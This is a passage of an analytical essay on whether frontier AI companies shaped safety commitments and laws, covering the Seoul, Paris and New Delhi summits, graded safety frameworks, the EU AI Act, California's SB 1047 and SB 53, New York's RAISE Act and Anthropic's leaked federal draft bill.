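The Paris summit of February 2025 was therefore a deadline for both sides. The companies partly met theirs, as most of the large developers had a framework by then or soon afterwards. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page recorded additional signatories on 7 February, days before the summit. The total reached 20 with Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax.

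The governments did worse. In Paris they agreed on no shared thresholds, set up no body to review the companies' frameworks, and did not decide what should happen to a company that had not written one. Britain, which had helped obtain the Seoul promises, did not sign the summit's closing statement, and neither did the United States.

In New Delhi a year later, companies made promises on different subjects. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers among the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish, by the next summit, anonymised figures on how people use their systems, and to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultures. They are to report progress through existing channels such as the G7's Hiroshima process. According to Construction World's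 *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), they remain free to choose their own tools and test methods.

These commitments are useful, especially for people whose languages the models handle badly, but they require little of the leading companies. Anthropic, for example, had been publishing data on the use of Claude since February 2025. The commitments contain nothing about thresholds, severe risks or stopping. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that risks from child safety to loss of control "were discussed in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but did not reach the official outcome (*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

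| Text | On stopping | Who judges the risk | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | A temporary pause in training if safety work falls behind | Anthropic, whose board approves changes to the policy | One company's promise |
| British paper, October 2023 | Preparations to pause | The company, with outside checks and notice to government | Advice |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | The company, with government input "as appropriate" | Promise by 16 companies, later 20 |
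| Paris summit, February 2025 | Nothing new | Nothing new | Deadline for the Seoul frameworks |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Nothing | Nothing on severe risk | Promise by at least 11 companies |

Industry devised the form of the commitments and produced the first working example. Governments pressed companies to sign, brought in more signatories and, in October 2023, proposed some stricter ideas, most of which were dropped in Seoul.

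### The case that this was capture

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture and was one of about 100 people invited to Bletchley, predicted much of this before the first summit. *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears* (Stacey and Milmo, The Guardian, 21 October 2023) reported that he accused powerful technology companies of trying to "capture" the meeting. He believed that heads of government were about to agree a style of regulation that would let companies keep developing "god-like" AI almost unchecked. Six days after the article appeared, the British government recommended that companies set their own thresholds.

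Leahy's complaint differed from Ng's and LeCun's because he took the danger seriously and thought the remedy far too weak. His warning is a rare form of the weak-rules version of the critique, in which the talk of catastrophe is true and the companies still benefit because they write the response.

Georg Riekeles and Max von Thun reached a similar conclusion on competition grounds in *AI won't be safe until we rein in Big Tech*, a version of which also appeared in The Guardian. They argued that nobody can trust self-regulation by individual companies, "let alone Big Tech", to make AI safe and open. They wanted governments to tackle monopoly power and suggested imposing special legal duties on the largest AI models and the cloud services that host them, perhaps through the EU's Digital Markets Act. On this view, a better safety framework would not help much, because the company that wrote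 it would be just as dominant.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) gives the most developed account of how voluntary safety work could hold off law. It draws on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 observation that programmers can use code to reduce the burden the law places on them. The code may avoid an existing law, as file-sharing networks tried to do with copyright, or help to change future law. Yew and Judge class AI evaluations, the tests on which safety frameworks depend, as a way of changing future law.

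Their argument works as follows:

- companies present the tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has reached a dangerous level, so the public can rely on the companies' promises to act at that level;
- the same companies describe the science of testing as "nascent", so legislators should wait and pay for research instead of writing detailed rules;
- the research makes the tests look more authoritative, which strengthens the case for relying on the companies' promises.

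Yew and Judge quote OpenAI calling evaluation practices "nascent" in 2023, and Amodei, who in a 2024 letter on a Californian safety bill gave the young state of the science as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In their account, public safety institutes and university researchers with company grants then lend the arrangement their credibility. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to deprive a larger fire of fuel.

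British officials had evidently picked up the word "nascent" by October 2023, when they wrote that "given the nascent science of AI evaluation" nobody could yet define tests that would detect every risk reliably. They were right about the science, which Cotra still found unsettled three years later, but the claim can also be convenient for a company that makes it.

The companies' position is also less contradictory than it looks. A test can show that one model has a dangerous ability without being able to prove that another lacks it. That would justify acting on a bad result and some caution about writing a particular test into law, but it doesn't justify relying on good results, as a company does each time it releases a model after finding that it has not crossed a threshold.

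Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests fail or that companies describe them dishonestly. They describe an effect, whereas Carpenter and Moss also require intent. Anthropic's hope of inspiring policymakers comes closest to a statement of intent in these texts, but it does not establish an intent to capture regulation, since a company that wanted strict laws would also publish a model for them. Companies' responses to proposed laws are better evidence. The AI Now Institute contrasts the government's willingness to follow industry expertise on testing with much of the industry's fight against California's narrow 2024 bill.

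The public does not seem to have wanted companies in charge. The British government published a survey of people in nine countries on the same day that it called companies best placed to decide. When asked whom they would trust with overall responsibility for ensuring AI is safe, people in seven of those countries most often chose an AI safety institute.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

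The simplest test is to count frameworks. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with a published framework. Six signatories of the Seoul commitments had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also concludes that eight of the 20 signatories had not honoured the commitment, including all three Chinese companies.

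Mistral's absence is the most embarrassing, since the deadline fell at a summit in Paris, where it is based. In the summer of 2026, more than a year after the deadline, reviewers were still urging Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish a full framework. No government appears to have penalised any of the eight companies, and the commitments gave governments no means to do so.

Researchers have also graded what the companies did publish, first within days of the British paper. Ó hÉigeartaigh's group of 15 researchers gave each company two points for each of the government's 42 practices that it met and one point for each that it might meet. At least two people checked each score. Anthropic came first with 82 percent, partly because one category rewarded the kind of policy that only Anthropic had published. Meta came last with 48 percent, having lost marks on protecting model weights and preventing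 misuse. A company that publishes its weights can hardly do well on either, so the government's list, though voluntary, favoured closed models.

Three later studies used different standards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the 2023 White House commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12 published frameworks with risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026.

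| Study | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2023 | 42 practices on the British government's list | Anthropic 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58%, Meta 48% |
| White House study, 2025 | Promises the companies had made | The six Frontier Model Forum members averaged 74.4% and all scored at least 66%; the other ten scored lower |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Risk management in safety-critical industries | Between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18% |
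| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Experts' judgement of the frameworks | From B− (Anthropic) to F (DeepSeek and Mistral) |

The leading companies score well when researchers grade them against promises they helped to write, and badly when researchers apply the standards of industries in which failure kills people. Both results can be right, because the first measures whether the companies did what they said and the second measures whether what they said was enough. Stelling and colleagues grant that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculated that a company that copied the best practice of each of its rivals would score 54 percent, three times the median, so the industry could do much better using practices that already exist.

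The Frontier Model Forum's members had an advantage in the White House study because the Forum had published technical guidance on putting such commitments into practice. Critics could see this guidance as the industry defining its own compliance, though publishing it is also what one would hope for from a trade body.

Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether companies had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains that a reviewer who grades such commitments as written has to interpret them, so two reviewers may disagree. Companies could avoid this by first translating each commitment into specific controls, as they do for financial audits, but they or the firms they hire usually write those controls.

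Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported civil society's worry that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments through a novel way of releasing models. In the best-known case, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" version, weeks before it published a safety report. The Seoul signatories had promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly, but the text sets no deadline. Google's critics had the better reading of the promise's purpose, since a report is most useful before people start using the model, but Google could plausibly say that it had complied with its wording.

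The largest retreat was from pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided commitments to pause unilaterally when a model approached a red line, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. The reviewers single out version 3.0 as a "walk-back on pause commitments". It appeared in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit, whose commitments did not mention pausing.

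This was arguably allowed, since the Seoul text lets a company change its approach if it explains why. The companies also have a serious argument for weakening the pledge, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But that was equally true when they signed, and it is also a good argument for legislation. If no company can reasonably stop unless the others do, separate promises will fail in the situation they were written for, and only a rule that binds all of them can work.

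### From promises to law

The usual reply to the capture charge is that summits can't legislate, so they shouldn't be blamed for producing no law. Twenty-eight governments that disagree on many issues could sign a voluntary text in a day, while a treaty would have taken years and might have been just as vague. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for strict rules, took roughly this view of the New Delhi summit. He told AFP, in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), that the most important thing was "that there are any commitments at all", and that countries should build on them to develop binding ones.

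The European Union and California have since written something like the Seoul commitments into law. The EU's AI Act, which lawmakers had begun drafting long before Bletchley, places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. In July 2025 independent experts, with Bengio among the chairs, completed a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires signatories to have a framework much like those promised in Seoul, to consider four risks (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), and to report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, by criteria that they set themselves and have to justify.

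California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a broader bill. Since January 2026, the law has required frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from misleading the public about their compliance. A violation can cost up to $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of any covered company's yearly revenue.

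California's law and the European rules both took their form from the companies' documents, but legislators and experts changed some of the content. The California law counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the one in Anthropic's first policy. European regulators also decide which risks a company must examine, a choice the Seoul text had left to the companies.

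There is some evidence that legal requirements changed what companies do. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the European and American deadlines approached, which suggests that the law did more than describe existing practice. Its reviewers still thought the new versions sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

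California's law nevertheless mostly copies what the leading firms already did. They were already publishing frameworks, and the state made publication compulsory. They were also revising them at will, and the law still lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, much as the Seoul text did. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework a month after the law took effect. The law omits the promise to stop, which would have constrained the companies most and which they have since weakened. A company in California now risks a fine for misdescribing its safeguards, but not for choosing weak ones. The EU code keeps a version of the promise to stop, so it comes closer to turning the Seoul commitments into law.

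One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described a large company's motive for wanting a law that makes competitors catch up with what it already does. That motive doesn't fit California, where smaller competitors are exempt from the framework duty. It fits Europe better, because the threshold there is ten times lower and several of the companies without a framework, including Mistral, want to sell their models in the EU. But independent experts, not a company, made the final decisions on the European text. The rules therefore cover the rivals of an incumbent that hoped to impose its own practices on them, but they also subject the incumbent to an examiner it did not choose.

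## What the firms lobbied for and what became law

Once governments began drafting laws, companies had to take positions on particular clauses. Records of these positions include an OpenAI paper that a journalist obtained, company letters about California bills, and an Anthropic draft of a federal law that leaked in October 2026.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour won the British election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and make the AI Safety Institute independent of ministers. Making the agreements binding would have fixed the main weakness of the Bletchley promises.

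The government then postponed the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to stay in step with the new Trump administration and worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now preferred a wider bill that would also cover copyright. By December 2026 Parliament had passed no law on frontier AI.

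The weak-rules version of the capture charge predicts this outcome, and the timing looks bad for the government, which signed its memorandum with Anthropic in the same month as the first reported delay. But little is known about what the companies told ministers about the bill. There is better evidence of American influence, since Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement. A government that fears losing investment may also drop a bill before any company asks it to.

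### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, attached duties to uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, and barely covered general-purpose models. When governments and the European Parliament set out to add such models, OpenAI objected. Perrigo reported in *Time* in June 2023 that the company had sent officials a paper the previous September in which it argued that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. On that view, most duties should fall on the businesses that use a model. One of the European experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described the same aim of shifting requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to deployers.

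In May 2023, Altman publicly supported one form of AI regulation and objected to another. On 16 May he asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. Eight days later, in London, he said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, a threat he withdrew within days. These positions are compatible, since he could want licences for future, more dangerous models and still object to duties on current ones. But the licensing proposal had not been drafted, while the European duties were about to become law.

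OpenAI got part of what it wanted. The final Act doesn't treat a general-purpose model as high-risk merely because someone could use it that way, but it does impose separate duties on developers of these models.

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing those duties with codes of conduct. Mistral was among the companies pressing for lighter rules, and its advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Mistral had good reason to resist a fixed cost that OpenAI could bear more easily. But it was asking for self-regulation, the outcome critics usually accuse large American firms of seeking.

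An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that industry also tried to have the Act's exemption for open-source models defined very broadly, and to raise its compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. A broad exemption would mostly help companies that publish weights, such as Meta and Mistral, while higher thresholds would help any company with a model just above the proposed cutoff. Neither change would raise a rival's costs. Legislators set the threshold at 10^25 operations and exempted open models from some of the duties, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

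When the code of practice for these duties appeared in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. That month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years.

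The firms got much of what they lobbied for. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The duties on general-purpose models had already applied for almost a year by then.

So the rules on frontier models took effect on time, while people screened by an algorithm for a job or a loan must wait for protection. The signatories of the 2023 open letter feared roughly this order of priorities. But the frontier laboratories are harder to blame for it, since much of the public pressure for delay came from European manufacturers and start-ups, and the Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

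### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was the clearest test of what the leading firms wanted. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued in August 2024 that Congress, not a state, should make such rules. The venture capital firm a16z, Ng and LeCun also opposed the bill, while Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported it. The bill was the best chance the firms had been offered by 2024 to get a strict safety law.

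The entry-barrier version of the critique can still hold, though in a weaker form. Like the exemption in the worked example, the $100 million test spared small developers. The large firms' opposition to a strict rule that applied mainly to them therefore doesn't show how they would have responded to one that applied to everyone.

Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it asked for amendments, including a limit on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and legislators adopted several of them. In August it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In a post of 7 December 2026, Amodei says he concluded early that Newsom would veto the bill unless at least one large company was neutral, and that the large companies hated it far more than they hated ordinary legislation. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026)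 reproduces the post in Chinese.

By this account, Amodei spent several hours a day on the bill for weeks. He drafted alternative structures for it and wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. He also asked other companies what would soften their opposition, but those companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He says one investor made "mafia-style" threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

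He is an interested witness, but the published letters support the outline of his account. It also explains how a company can sincerely weaken a bill. The amendments helped Anthropic, which would have had to comply, and they may also have been the only way to get Newsom's signature. He vetoed the bill anyway on 29 September 2024, partly on the ground that it regulated models by size and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

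### The laws that passed

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following the European code or an agreement with federal testers. Meta had set up a political fund to back Californian candidates friendly to AI.

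Critics call SB 53 a diluted law. Amodei replies, in the post that 凤凰网 translated, that Anthropic wrote a stronger draft, which was one of the inputs to the bill. He says the bill's sponsor then had to compromise until another large company would at least stay neutral. If that is right, the companies that resisted SB 1047 also set the limits of its successor, SB 53, without having to defeat it.

New York's RAISE Act changed more visibly. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. TechCrunch reported that, after industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of the bill with language close to SB 53. She signed it in December on that basis. The changes removed the release ban and cut the largest fine to $3 million. OpenAI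 and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

Among the state laws, New York's is the best single case for the version of the capture critique that says industry lobbies for weak rules. In Seoul, the leading companies promised not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. The first draft of New York's law would have made a similar commitment a legal duty. Industry lobbied against that provision, and the final law left it out. The record doesn't include the clause-by-clause correspondence that would show which company asked for which deletion.

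Illinois followed in early 2026 with SB 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei counts it with SB 53 and RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped to pass. In December he called it the strongest in the country, and he argued that SB 53 had made it possible to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. A weak first law can therefore lead to stricter ones, the opposite of what Olney predicted for the railroads. It is too early to tell how many of these bills will become law or how strictly any state will enforce them.

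### Washington and the fight over state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mostly asked the leading companies to report what they were doing, so they did not have to fight it. President Trump repealed it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

OpenAI's requests to the new administration were very different from the licensing Altman had proposed. In March 2025 it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would give companies relief from state AI laws. Google also asked Washington to override state rules on frontier models. In May a senator asked Altman about requiring government approval before a model's release, and Altman said that would be "disastrous".

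Altman might have changed his mind because the agency he imagined in 2023 had no details yet, or because he had come to think the risks were smaller. Either way, OpenAI argued against licensing in 2025, when it had a bigger market to protect than in 2023 and so more reason to want a licence if its aim was to keep out competitors.

Congress came close to giving the companies more than any summit could have. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. The leading firms were not united, as Amodei had argued against the ban in The New York Times. Supporters tried again with a defence bill late that year and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that curbs the states' ability to regulate AI, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. A president can use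 an order to threaten states with lawsuits and withhold federal money, but not to repeal their laws.

Amodei told his critics in December that Anthropic spent most of 2025 and 2026 defending against such attempts, and that it funded groups to oppose Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Industry money therefore went to both sides, so it is misleading to speak of what "the AI companies" wanted from Congress.

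### Three proposals in the summer of 2026

Anthropic had asked only for transparency until June 2026, when it changed its position. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have burdened companies and missed the real risks. Transparency would provide evidence for better rules later. He thought that evidence now existed, chiefly in Mythos's ability to find security flaws.

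The explanation resembles the one that Yew and Judge regard as a way to delay law. But a company that was only stalling would have kept saying so. Anthropic instead published Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework that asks for:

- tests, published risk reports and a review by at least one independent evaluator;
- a security programme that protects model weights from thieves inside and outside the company;
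- government power to block or deter a dangerous deployment;
- fines that are tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

The rules would cover four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

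Whether the accusation holds depends on whom the framework covers. It would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and have either $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research. That leaves out nearly every start-up, but a young company with no sales could meet the financial test through its research spending. LeCun's new firm raised $1.03 billion, so it would just meet that test if it spent all of the money on research in a year. The framework would reach the few newcomers that could challenge Anthropic soonest, which is also what one would expect of a rule aimed at the most capable models.

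Hassabis published his proposal in July. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) describes a self-regulatory body of AI experts modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbrokers pay for. FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, and brokers who deal with the public have to join.

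According to Axios, reviews of new models by Hassabis's proposed body would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling in the market. The proposal therefore fits both versions of the capture charge, at different times. In its early years it would be self-regulation with federal backing. If membership became compulsory, a newcomer would need the approval of a body that its largest competitors finance, which is much closer to the Civil Aeronautics Board than anything Altman asked the Senate for. Federal supervision could prevent abuse, but a federal agency also supervised the airlines in Stigler's example.

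In the Financial Times, Altman proposed an American-led forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The forum would set safety standards and certify the countries and companies that met them, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. That leverage consists largely of American companies' products, including those of his own company. A government that could run a good open-weight model on its own computers would need this access less, so the forum would give its members a reason to prefer closed models even if it never restricted open ones.

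All three men wanted the United States to set the terms, and none proposed a wide crackdown on AI. Axios pointed out that their companies already have the lawyers, security staff and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers don't. The thresholds in Amodei's proposal largely address this concern. The published outlines of the other two proposals leave it to whoever writes the rules.

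### Permission to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. But American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer customers.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei thought coordination would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Six days after the essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but object to an agreement, which they argue would give customers less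 for their money.

The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

A slowdown by the leading companies alone would help competitors catch up, whereas a moat keeps them out. If the leaders halved their pace while a follower three months behind kept up its own, the gap would shrink by half a month every month and close in six months. In practice followers learn from the leaders' models, so they would probably slow down too, but a slowdown would still be an odd way to protect a lead.

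The slowdown could benefit the leaders in two other ways. It could save them money, because companies in a race spend more on chips and researchers than they would if they all agreed to spend less. That is the classic complaint about cartels, and the plaintiffs make a version of it. The slowdown could also protect the leaders' position if a law then held every company to the same pace, because no rival could move faster and overtake them. The same limit on speed would suit someone who fears losing control of AI.

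The request for an exemption doesn't fit either the entry-barrier or the weak-rules version of the critique well. The companies sought relief from a binding law, as the weak-rules version predicts, but so that they could do less of what they profit from. The most suspicious part of the request is its breadth, because safety talks need much less protection than a general immunity provides.

### The White House prefers self-policing

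Trump brought the heads of the leading companies to the White House on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". The accord provides for four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

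The accord has no penalties and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only a start, while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. Two of the main critics of regulation among the signatories got nearly everything they could have wanted, and the founders and investors whom KQED found celebrating in San Francisco two weeks later were also pleased. Small and large firms wanted the same thing, as one would expect if the aim was weak rules.

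Part of the explanation is the president, not the companies. He had resisted regulation since taking office because he wanted to win a race with China. His officials had also intervened twice that summer, first against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then by delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios reported that the officials privately considered a fully hands-off policy untenable. A government that praises self-policing but stops particular models with improvised orders gives companies little legal certainty and can favor its friends over its enemies. That may be why Anthropic, which had bad relations with the administration, cared so much about limiting official discretion when it drafted a bill.

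### The draft that leaked

Politico published that draft on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that congressional staff had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, so the company turned it into one and shared the text with a few offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

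Comparing the two documents shows whether Anthropic asked for the same things in private as in public. The main rival bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. The comparison draws on *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

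| | Anthropic's public framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Qualified and independent; governments and industry develop standards for them | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; the laboratory may pay them | Must meet standards and hold a licence |
| Blocking a model | Government has the legal authority, with safeguards against misuse | Commerce must win a court order by proving a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm | Easier than under Anthropic's draft, in Hashim's judgement |
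| State laws on frontier AI | Congress overrides them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overridden; state legislatures and courts also lose the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Overridden, without that additional limit |

The draft's threshold for mass harm matched SB 53's. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

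Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to stop a model than it already was, because it would take that power from the states without giving the federal government much of its own. If so, Anthropic was privately offering Congress less than it had publicly demanded. The draft was clearly weaker on evaluators, since the framework called for standards and the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set any. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to be cheap and undemanding.

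Other parts of the draft were stricter than the law at the time. It would have required outside evaluation nationwide and made evaluators report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Hashim thought its provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

In his December post, Amodei conceded that the company should not have circulated something that looked like a complete bill and that its clause on state laws was too broad. He said he hadn't read the draft because he did not consider it a serious attempt to pass a law. That is strange, since he says he read SB 1047 repeatedly. Congressional offices had no way of knowing that he had not read the text they were considering.

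Amodei defended the requirement to go to court. He argued that an agency with unlimited power over releases is under no pressure to follow a rigorous process and may approve them loosely. An agency that has to justify itself to a judge tends to be more careful, so a rule that sounds lax can be strict in practice. The argument has some merit, but a law can require an agency to give reasons without making it sue before it acts. In June, Amodei himself had used the aviation regulator as his model, and it can act first and defend the order in court afterwards.

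Carpenter and Moss's test depends on what the company intended. Anthropic had a clear motive to protect itself, since the administration had blocked foreigners from using its models four months earlier. It may also have been trying to head off stronger law, because the draft would have removed the state laws that were getting stricter. This second reading is less likely because Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause within days, and by December Amodei wanted federal law to serve mainly as a floor that states could exceed.

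Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), went further than the June framework. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier when safety requires it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also delayed training of its own.

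Congress may soon test these promises. By 4 December, according to the newsletter Transformer, it was considering three main proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is almost what Altman requested in 2023 and rejected in 2025. None has become law, and the companies' private lobbying on them will be better evidence of their positions than the essays are.

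### Did regulation kill open models?

LeCun and Ng predicted in 2023 that fear of catastrophe would lead governments to regulate open models out of existence. Three years later, no major Western jurisdiction has banned them. The EU exempts them from some duties, and SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with large revenues. Biden's order commissioned a study of open weights, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department's advisers recommended monitoring them but not restricting them. The Trump administration encouraged American companies to release more open models, and in August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, its first open language models since GPT-2.

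Open models have kept up, too. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

The critics could answer that their prediction failed because people heeded the warning. Ng, LeCun and the other signatories of the Mozilla statement campaigned against restrictions, and some of the exemptions exist because they and companies like Meta and Mistral asked for them. This explanation is plausible for the European exemption. But if a campaign defeated the large laboratories' supposed project, the laboratories didn't control policy.

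Some developers have become less open, but for their own reasons. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published. He cited safety, though he also had a commercial reason.

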